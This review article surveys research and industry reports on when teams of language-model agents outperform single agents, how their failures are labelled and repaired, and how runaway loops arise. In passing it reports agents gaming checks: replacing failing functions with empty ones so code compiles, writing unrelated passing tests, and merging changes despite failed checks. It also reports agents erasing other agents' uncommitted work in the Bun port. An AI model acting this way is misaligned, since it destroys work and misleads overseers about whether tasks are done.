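In all six benchmarks, the agent works without interacting with a user. Yang and Shi tested the rule in customer service, where a simulated customer gives information gradually and may ask for things that company policy forbids. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six small or mid-sized models on τ²-bench, a benchmark with airline, retail and telecom cases.

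Yang and Shi's team of agents had an orchestrator, the only agent that spoke to the customer; a database agent, the only one that called tools; and a policy advisor. The researchers capped the tokens that the whole team could write in each conversation, with a limit based on the single agent's use. Matching the team and the single agent on total tokens would have mostly penalised the team for rereading prompts, because in the pilot the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote.

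The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. On average it trailed by 28 percentage points, with an interval from 12 to 44. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain, it trailed by 13 and 22 points. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times its median number of tokens. The main reason to have a policy advisor was to reduce wrongful database changes, but the team made no measurable difference to their number. Many conversations ran out of budget or ended with nothing done.

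The design was seriously flawed because the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its write orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the main experiment with it. Their result is strong evidence against one poorly informed team and a good illustration of what a handoff can lose, but a better-built team might have done much better. They also could not tell whether the team's disadvantage grew with the model's ability, since the estimated slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68.

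The simulated customer also affected the result. When Yang and Shi switched to the benchmark's default simulator, the tie in the combination closest to 45% became a 10-point gain for the team.

### Coding with current models

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tests a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on NL2Repo, a benchmark for building whole software repositories. A main agent with subagents of the same model scored 2.9 points higher than a single agent (interval −3.3 to 8.4) and cost 3.83 times as much. With weaker, cheaper subagents, the team scored 2.4 points lower than the single agent and cost 1.7 times as much.

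Using cheap subagents didn't save money because the main agent's own cost rose to 1.6 times what the single agent cost for the entire job. The single agent outperformed both teams at every matched budget from about $1 to $5. *Delegent* (2026), which builds its system on Anthropic's Claude Code, claims that a team can lower costs without lowering performance, so the savings may depend on how work is delegated.

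Parallel work did save time. On NL2Repo, a team of agents reached 80% of the single agent's final score in 10 minutes, while the single agent took 15 minutes to reach the same point. That time saving may be worth paying for when a developer is waiting for the result, regardless of the final score.

Repeating the experiment also changed the result. Across 30 tasks, the team with same-model subagents was 3.1 points ahead at twice the cost in one run, and 1.2 points ahead at 3.2 times the cost in another. Small samples are a general problem in this field. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a success rate based on ten runs, so it relies on pooled results from 1,902 runs.

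### Larger teams and trained orchestrators

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents with two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller team size in decentralized teams. The curve they fitted to the number of turns extrapolates to 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. They fitted it to averages for a few arrangements, so it mixes the effect of having more agents with the effect of letting them talk more.

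*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of web development, found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. But total token use, which is what the developer pays for, kept rising as agents were added.

Other designs may scale further. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents, while the systems it compares itself with level off or decline. Its agents have no orchestrator or assigned jobs. They publish messages to a common store and cite the ones they find useful, which makes important messages easier to find. The paper attributes the other systems' decline to agents having to read an unlimited number of messages. Because no agent waits for another, the group also handles failures well. In one test, eight agents still solved 22% of the problems when each missed four in five steps.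 However, 128 agents also make many more attempts than one, so gains with team size don't by themselves show that the messages help enough to justify the resources they use.

Most of these experiments used an ordinary language model instructed to act as an orchestrator, but developers have begun to train models for the role. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes the resulting "agent swarm", in which an orchestrator creates subagents during the run and has them work in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the best-documented commercial example. Moonshot trained its orchestrator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The company reports swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later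 K2.6.

The training includes a measure called critical steps, which is meant to distinguish real parallel progress from work split up only to look parallel. The PlanCraft team split its work needlessly when it sent one subagent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could see. A trained orchestrator might learn not to split such a job. Moonshot has not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the training or to separate its effect from that of the extra agents. The number of subagents a system can run also doesn't show that it needed them.

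## What the records of failed runs show

The PlanCraft traces helped explain why teams did so badly on that benchmark. Several research groups have studied traces systematically. They collect traces from many runs, describe what went wrong in each, turn the descriptions into a fixed set of labels, and apply the labels to a larger collection.

Labels are of little use unless different people assign the same ones, so researchers measure agreement. A simple percentage is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 runs as "agreed too early". Even if they choose at random, they will agree on about 82 runs, mostly because neither of them marked those runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

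$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If the two people agree on 90 runs, kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known set of labels is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed it from 150 traces with the help of expert annotators, who reached a kappa of 0.88 labelling independently. A language model using the same definitions reached 0.77 against the human labels. Agreement was 0.79 on systems not used to develop the taxonomy. The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents.

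The table gives each kind of failure as a share of all the labels. One run can have several labels, so these are not shares of runs.

| Group | Share of labels | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
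| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In the first group, for example, a team asked to build a Wordle game with a new word every day built one with a fixed word list. In the second, an agent in charge of a user's phone learned the required username format but did not tell its supervisor, whose logins then failed. In the third, a team approved a chess program that compiled but did not check it against the rules of chess, and the program had bugs when it ran.

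Despite the name, most "inter-agent misalignment" failures don't require more than one agent. Only ignoring another agent's input and withholding information clearly require several agents, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. A single agent can also repeat a step, act against its own reasoning or approve bad code. The main studies of failed runs labelled only teams, so they can't establish whether the extra agents caused the failures. To find out, researchers would have to label single-agent runs of the same tasks in the same way.

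The shares also depend on the kinds of systems in the sample. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different parties and keep their contexts private. It argues that three MAST failures, including repeated steps, require a shared process and so do not occur in that setting. Some failures that do occur there have no MAST label, such as an agent never discovering that another has a capability it needs.

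The shares also differ between versions of MAST. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three groups, based on just over 200 traces. *Maat* (2026), which presents a system for checking the work that agents pass on, omits the frequencies of individual failures because the latest revision of MAST had changed them.

### Newer models

The MAST traces come from GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama models, which developers have since replaced. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same labels to runs of three later models. The frequencies it reports as its own match the MAST figures almost exactly, including 11.8% for disobeying the task and 9.1% for incorrect verification. A new sample would be unlikely to match so closely, so the paper probably reprints the original figures. If so, they don't confirm that newer models fail in the same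 way.

Its comparison of failed and successful runs is more useful. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. So newer models still approve bad work. But incorrect verification is bound to be more common in failed runs, because approving work is only a mistake if the work is bad.

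Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, labelled 536 failed runs of web tasks on three frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They reduced MAST to four categories and assigned each run a main one. In 38% of runs, the main failure was an execution problem that the agents left unresolved. In 26% it was a mismatch between plan, action and outcome, in 23% a violated constraint, and in 13% repetition without progress. Repetition, the most frequent failure in MAST, was the least frequent here. The tasks and categories differ between the two studies, so this doesn't show that newer models repeat themselves less.

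Some failures also have a technical cause that has little to do with teamwork. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent methods, describes an extreme case with the small model Qwen-2.5-14B. On a mathematics test, 57% of the failures occurred because the model did not follow the required output format, for example when listing the agents to recruit.

### Who assigns the labels

Labeling thousands of traces by hand would take a very long time, so researchers leave most of the work to language models. Two models may label the same trace very differently. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two models' labels with the existing MAST labels on 851 traces. They used Macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on all 14 labels and runs from 0 to 1. A model scores well on a label if it finds most of the traces that have it and adds it to few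 others. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36 to 0.37, depending on the prompt, and a smaller model scored 0.13 to 0.17.

These scores are low partly because rare labels count as much as common ones, and several labels had fewer than 20 examples. A language model assigned many of the existing labels, so when a tested model disagrees with one of those labels, either model could be wrong. The smaller model's score rose to 0.35 when Liu and colleagues told it how the agents were connected and which failures were typical of that arrangement. But the hint included how often each label occurred in earlier traces, so the model may have scored higher by relying on those frequencies rather than by reading the new traces better.

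Liu and colleagues also found that the kinds of failure differed strongly between arrangements. But each framework in the MAST traces uses only one arrangement, so the difference could come from the prompts, the tasks or anything else that varies between frameworks.

One of these traces shows why a failure's label is a poor guide to its cause. A team was building a file-transfer tool, and the reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, which passed the next review. This could correctly be labeled as ignored input, drifting from the task or incorrect verification, but we can't tell from any of these labels whether a better tester, a better reviewer or a clearer handoff would have prevented the failure.

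Human annotators also disagree. In Luan and colleagues' study, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 on the main category. After a fourth reviewed their work, the final categories differed from the three annotators' combined labels in 21% of the runs.

### Debates that end in a wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, using openly available models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Teams usually had three, five or seven agents, and most debates could last up to five rounds. Of the 3,543 debates that ended in a wrong answer, they studied the 3,211 that had gone beyond the first round.

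GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate and proposed labels, which the researchers merged into six broad groups and narrower labels. On 200 debates that people had also labelled, the automatic labels scored an F1 of 0.91 for the broad groups and 0.84 for the narrower labels.

Failed recovery occurred in 94.9% of these debates, meaning that the agents did not find or keep the better answer after an error or disagreement appeared. A high rate is expected because the sample contains only debates that continued past the first round and still ended wrong, and almost any such debate includes a failed recovery.

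The narrower labels are more informative. In 62.1% of the failed debates, the agents kept a wrong interpretation of the question after someone had offered a correction or an alternative. Premature consensus, where agents agree without independently checking the answer, occurred in 59.6%. An accounting team would do this if it accepted that the missing €30 was an underpayment just because the first agent proposed it. Most failed debates had several labels, and 78.6% had problems with both consensus and recovery, so the counts do not show which problem came first or mattered most.

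Sometimes an agent started with the right answer, but the other agents' view prevailed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view. Pitre and colleagues counted such cases. In the table, the first two result columns are shares of all debates, and the last is calculated from them.

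| Agents | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority overridden | Approximate success rate of correct minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

Part of this decline is expected because a lone agent with the right answer has to persuade two others in a team of three but six in a team of seven. The larger teams also took only some of the tests. A simple majority vote would have overruled every one of these minorities.

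Overall, debate raised accuracy from 38.7% for the first-round majority to 55.8% for the final answer. Accuracy rose on five of the six tests for which Pitre and colleagues report this comparison, and fell only on ethical questions, from 70.5% to 61.5%. Some of the gain probably came from agents that gave no answer in the first round, and from teams in which only some agents could read the evidence.

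The researchers compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. On MuSiQue and a similar test, HotpotQA, giving teams access to evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% (95% interval for the reduction, 33 to 44 percentage points). Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often failed to recover after an agent gave no answer, and they more often overrode a minority that had the correct answer. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made answers switch back and forth less often but did not reduce failures.

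These comparisons are stronger evidence than the label counts because the researchers chose the configurations and used answer keys to decide which debates had failed. The benefit of retrieval also fits the theory about new information, but the smallest team in the study had three agents, so a single agent might have gained just as much from retrieval.

### Errors in successful debates

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended in the right answer, and 91.2% of them contained at least one error. The table compares these 500 debates with failed debates on the same six tests.

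| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Wrong interpretation kept after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

Reasoning errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones, and so were errors in using tools or evidence. If these first mistakes had decided the outcome, they should have been more common in the failed debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether agents recover from their mistakes, and they recommend checking evidence and preserving disagreement before a team settles on an answer.

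However, the comparison has a serious weakness because the prompt for labelling failed debates included the outcome, while the prompt for successful debates did not. A model that has to explain a failure will look for an error that nobody corrected. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this difference and interpret only the large gaps.

The paper's own data suggest that even large gaps may be unreliable. A separate experiment on predicting errors used 152 pairs of debates, each with one right and one wrong final answer to the same question. A language model that was not told the outcomes labelled 134 of the 304 debates as showing premature consensus, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. The gap between 20% and 71% may therefore come largely from the labelling, or from failed debates having harder questions.

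Early agreement is not always a bad sign. When agents agreed in the first round, they were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for debates that went on longer. Agents agree quickly on easy questions, and usually on the right answer. A label that treats unchecked agreement as an error will therefore also apply to many debates that reached the right answer.

The label for failed recovery after a disagreement has a related problem, because its original definition refers to the correct final answer. For the 152 pairs, the researchers had to write a new definition that a labeller could apply without knowing the outcome. Even with the new definition, the label appeared about equally often in debates that ended in right answers and in those that ended in wrong ones.

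### Repairing a run or running it again

A stronger test of whether a label identifies a cause is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the run succeeds. Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, a framework organised like a software company. Improved prompts raised its successes on 32 programming tasks from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%), and a new arrangement of the agents raised them to 13 (40.6%). Most tasks still failed after either repair, and the gains could easily be chance. On mathematics problems with another framework, AG2, better prompts helped with both models tested, but a new arrangement clearly helped with only one.

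Language models also give different results from run to run, so a failed task may succeed on the next attempt without any repair. Luan and colleagues therefore compared repairs with running the task again. The 536 failures they studied came from 600 runs, in which three frameworks each attempted 200 web tasks.

With up to three attempts per method, a plain rerun fixed 6.9% of the failures. Asking the team to reflect on its failed answer fixed 4.3%, and giving it feedback from a separate critic fixed 3.7%. Feedback therefore brought no advantage over trying again. However, both feedback methods worked from the failed output, so the result is weak evidence about feedback based on a full trace.

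Some failed runs succeeded when repeated, and many successful runs failed. Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. Of the original 54, 39 failed at least once, even though the model's sampling temperature was zero. If a failed task succeeds once after a developer changes the prompt, that is therefore very weak evidence that the change helped.

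A rerun can get the right answer without fixing the problem that made the original run fail. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the web pages it had extracted did not contain the weather records. The reflection and critic versions reported that they could not determine the rate. The plain rerun also lacked the records but estimated 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted that answer.

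Luan and colleagues built a system that records every exchange with a model or tool, to distinguish fixes that work from reruns that succeed by chance. It can replay a failed run from the record up to a chosen step, insert an instruction and let the agents continue. The steps before the intervention stay the same, so any later change comes from the intervention or from new randomness.

Researchers used rules and a language model to look for suspicious steps, such as an action that contradicted the plan. A single instruction aimed at the detected problem repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for a single intervention at a random step without information about the problem. Evidence from a run's trace can therefore help fix it, even if the label given to the problem doesn't identify the original cause.

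The experiment does not show whether choosing the right step or giving the right instruction mattered more, because the targeted method did both. The method also had more than one chance, in a sense, because a language model checked each step of the run before the intervention. It left almost 80% of the failures unrepaired. The researchers applied it only to runs they knew had failed, so the results don't show how often it would interrupt and spoil a run that was going well.

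## What companies running multi-agent systems report

Most of the traces in these studies come from research frameworks. Companies that sell agents run larger systems, for customers or on their own code, and several have published accounts of what worked and what they abandoned.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's Research feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and the user's own files. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and return their findings. It can start more if the findings have gaps. At the end, a separate agent adds the citations.

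With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by splitting the question into tasks for subagents, while the single agent failed after searching slowly, one step at a time. Anthropic does not publish the two scores. If the 90.2% is a relative gain and the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%.

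The comparison did not match token budgets. In Anthropic's data, agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. By those averages, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the ratio on the internal test may have been different.

Anthropic attributes the benefit mainly to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. But Anthropic measured the 90.2% gain on a different test, and the 80% figure doesn't measure how well one agent would do with four times the tokens. Anthropic argues that one agent can't use that many because its context fills up. An agent that compacts its history could keep searching, though, and Anthropic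 reports no comparison with one. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, a centralized team did no better than a single agent.

Much of the work on the system went into teaching the lead agent to delegate. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Instructions could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Its prompt also matches effort to the task, from one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

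### When Anthropic recommends several agents

Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, published in January 2026, is more cautious. Anthropic had seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. In its tests, several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. It considers using several agents worthwhile in three situations: when irrelevant material would fill the main agent's context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when specialised agents would choose tools better or follow their instructions more closely.

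A customer-support agent that looks up an order may add more than 2,000 tokens of order history to its context before it starts diagnosing a technical fault. A subagent can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. When agents work in parallel, Anthropic says the main benefit is thoroughness, and that a team often takes longer overall than one agent because it does much more work. Its 2025 report that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% is consistent with this, because that figure compares the research system with its own earlier version, which ran its searches one after another.

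The third situation often arises when an agent has 20 or more tools and confuses similar ones. Anthropic suggests dividing the tools among specialised agents. It gives no figures for the benefit, and Kim and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this approach because their teams did not divide the tools. Before dividing them, Anthropic suggests trying a search tool that loads tool definitions only when the agent needs them, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

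Anthropic recommends that developers using several agents divide the work by the context it requires, not by job title. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons the code works as it does. When Anthropic gave separate agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, they used more tokens on coordination than on the work. For the firm's accounts, this suggests using one agent per customer to find the receipt, match the invoice and post the entry. Separate bank and invoice agents would have to exchange information about every fee.

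Anthropic makes an exception for checking. A verifier can test finished code without knowing how it was written, so the handoff can be short. The usual failure is that the verifier approves the work after running only one or two tests that pass. Anthropic therefore advises explicitly telling it to run the full test suite and to try inputs that should fail.

### Cognition's case against parallel writers

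Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, advised developers against multi-agent systems in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It was published the day before Anthropic described its multi-agent research system.

His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The subagent assigned to the background misunderstands its task and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another subagent builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in the original game. A final agent then has to combine the two mismatched parts.

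Giving both subagents the full original request reduces the misunderstandings but may not be enough. The bird and the background can still have different visual styles, because the request doesn't specify a style and neither subagent can see what the other chose. Yan argues more generally that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working in parallel make conflicting ones. He recommended a single agent with one continuous history, which a separate model could compress on very long tasks.

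This problem mostly affects agents that change things. Two subagents that search the same records waste tokens, but they don't change the records, and the orchestrator can ignore the duplicate results. If two agents post to the same ledger, however, one may record the missing €30 as a bank charge and the other as a customer's underpayment, and someone has to find and reverse the mistake. Yan noted that Claude Code's subagents at that time usually only answered questions and wrote no code. Anthropic's research subagents also only read, and in 2025 Anthropic thought most programming work was a poor fit for multiple agents. The two companies therefore disagreed less than their headlines suggested.

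### Extra agents that advise

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had found designs that worked. Most of them keep a single writer and use the other agents for judgement.

The clearest example is code review. An agent called Devin writes a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a codebase), and a second agent called Devin Review examines it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The two agents often go back and forth for several rounds before a person looks at the code.

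Cognition found that this worked best when the reviewer started without any of the writer's context. Yan gives two reasons. First, by the time Devin finishes, it may have spent hours reading files and fixing errors, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. The reviewer has a short context and looks up only what it needs. Second, the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question something the writer accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. But the reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for, so Devin has to filter the reviewer's comments. Otherwise, the agents could get stuck in a loop or do work that the user never wanted.

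Yan thinks it matters little that both agents may run on the same model, because any shared bias comes from training and training is now good. Li and Hai's measurements give some reason to doubt this, since repeated samples from one model made almost the same mistakes. But those samples all answered the same question, whereas a reviewer reads different text and does a different job. A reviewer may well catch a slip that a second attempt at writing would repeat, but it seems less likely to catch a mistake that comes from something the model learned wrongly.

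The figures also leave out how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, and how many Devin would have found by clearing its context and rereading its own code. They show that a second review finds problems, but not how much of the benefit depends on having a second agent.

Cognition had only partial success with another design, in which a small, fast model called SWE-1.5 consulted a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on problems it judged difficult. SWE-1.5 was too weak to know when or what to ask. Sharing its full context and asking broad questions helped, but the quality still depended on the weaker model. Cognition had better results when two leading models consulted each other, although Yan gives no numbers.

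Devin can also manage other Devins by splitting a large task among them, which means there is more than one writer. Yan describes several problems with this, including managers that gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on and acted as if the other agents could see the same information. He still considers free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

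### Many writers on one codebase

Some companies have gone much further and had dozens or hundreds of agents write code for one project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how Cursor, a code editor company, had agents build a web browser from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an experiment at Anthropic to build a program that translates C code into machine code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Anthropic, where Sumner works, bought Bun in December 2025.

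| Project | Agents at once | Time | Code written | Main check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (Lin) | hundreds | about a week | over 1 million lines | a judge agent after each cycle | not given |
| C compiler (Carlini) | 16 | two weeks | 100,000 lines | compiler test suites and an existing compiler | just under $20,000 |
| Bun (Sumner) | about 64 at peak | 11 days | about 1 million lines | Bun's existing test suite | about $165,000 |

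Yan argues that demonstrations like the browser and the compiler have a simple goal that software can check, and that most real software has no such goal. Bun is real software with many users, but its port also had one, because the new version had to behave like the old one.

Sumner also settled unstated decisions in the port before they could cause conflicts. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide for all the agents. Other agents analysed which code was responsible for freeing each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a shared file. In the Flappy Bird example, recording these decisions early would be like agreeing on the visual style before anyone draws the bird. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Although many agents wrote at once, the work was divided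 by file, so the port came close to having one writer for each file.

Separate workspaces keep agents from disturbing each other's unfinished work. Carlini gave each agent its own container with its own copy of the code. Sumner couldn't do this for 64 agents because that many copies of Bun's repository would have filled the disk. About two minutes into the first full run, agents that shared a folder began using commands that set aside or erased every uncommitted change in it, including other agents' work. Sumner banned these commands and split the agents among four copies of the repository, 16 to each.

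The finished pieces then have to be combined into one codebase. Carlini's agents claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Conflicts between their changes were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them.

Claims of this kind failed at Cursor. Agents held them too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Under a looser scheme, which rejected an update only if the shared state had changed in the meantime, nobody was in charge, and the agents chose small, safe tasks and avoided the hard ones. Cursor then had planners create the tasks and workers carry them out. It also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it delayed the work and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

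Tests were the main thing that let agents write code in parallel, because each agent could check whether its change worked without asking the others. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the original and the port. The suite makes almost 1.4 million checks on Linux. Sumner reports that the port passed it on every platform and that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

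Agents can go wrong when the check on their work is weaker. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Carlini found that agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, until he made the automatic checks stricter.

Tests also determine whether agents can divide the work. Carlini's agents made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to lie in those files. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

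Sumner also had two agents review each change. They saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed memory the library still needed. The code had compiled without errors. Sumner thinks fresh reviewers help because the agent that wrote the code is biased toward getting it accepted, while Yan thinks they help because their context is shorter. Neither tested his explanation, and Sumner's instruction to assume the code was wrong may explain part of the benefit.

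Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the Bun team has since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the code worked during debugging but failed for users. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes.

Cursor's browser experiment shows what can happen with weaker checks. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed to failing automatic checks, dozens of compiler errors and recent changes that were all merged despite failed checks. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he got a working browser window after Cursor had repaired the build. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor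 never meant the browser for outside use and had expected imperfections. Fortune (2026) presented the experiment as a hint of a future in which AI takes on entire projects.

### The missing comparisons

None of the three projects ran a single agent on the same job with the same number of tokens. Sumner compares the port with his estimate that it would have taken three engineers about a year, and Carlini compares the compiler's cost with what it would have cost him to write it. These comparisons help in deciding whether to use AI for such work, but not how many agents to use. A lecture at UT Austin similarly argues that the compiler proves agents can do such work, but not that 16 agents should be the default team.

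The best argument for parallel agents in the Bun port is the time they saved, which is a good reason to use them even if a single agent would have made fewer mistakes. If all 64 agents had worked throughout the 11 days, one agent at the same pace would have needed about 700 days. The actual figure is lower because 64 was the peak, but a single agent would still have taken far too long to be useful.

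Outsiders can check some of the results. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the new Bun was already widely used there. However, Bun 1.4.0 was still available only as a preview on 19 July 2026. Nobody outside the companies can repeat Anthropic's internal research test or check Cognition's bug count.

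The accounts openly describe difficulties, but mostly ones that their writers overcame. Carlini is an exception, listing faults that he tried hard to fix and couldn't, including that the compiler's output ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisation turned off. Teams that spent months on designs they didn't need appear only in a warning in Anthropic's guidance, which doesn't name them. Readers therefore can't tell how many attempts failed for each one that a company chose to describe. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like Bun's needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work.

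The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic sells tokens, so a customer running the same project would pay it $165,000 at list prices. It also put Sumner's port on the programme of its own developer event in Japan. Cognition and Cursor sell programming agents. Advice that would reduce a company's sales deserves more trust, and the clearest example is Anthropic's statement that better prompts for one agent have matched multi-agent systems that took months to build.

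## Runaway loops: how they arise and how to stop them

In the Bun port and the compiler project, the agents could tell from failing tests what work remained. An agent without such a test, or with one it cannot pass, may keep calling models and tools until the money runs out or somebody notices. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop. Every agent runs in a loop, but the loop becomes a fault when the run keeps coming back to the same costly calls and nothing effectively limits how often.

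### How runs fail to end

The simplest runaway loop arises when an agent retries a call that cannot succeed. If someone has revoked the agent's access to the invoice database, every search will return an error. Retrying makes sense after a temporary fault such as a timeout, but the error message may not make clear whether the fault is temporary. Ordinary code around the model can cause the same problem. LiteRAG, one of the projects that Hou and colleagues examined, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request, with no limit on attempts, until the program can read the plan and accepts it. When the model in an assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again, so each failure makes the next call longer.

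Two agents can also get into a loop by handing the same task back and forth. The bank subagent may treat a missing €30 as a question about the invoice, while the invoice subagent treats it as a question about the bank. Each handoff looks reasonable and each agent finishes its turn promptly, so a developer who reads only one agent's trace may not notice the loop.

A checker can keep a run going if its criteria conflict, because no output can satisfy them all. For example, no cash entry can equal both the invoice total of €4,900 and the bank receipt of €4,870. Even with compatible criteria, a checker that makes mistakes can cause many rounds. If it applies ten criteria and has an independent 20% chance of wrongly failing each one, perfect work passes only 11% of the time and needs about nine rounds on average.

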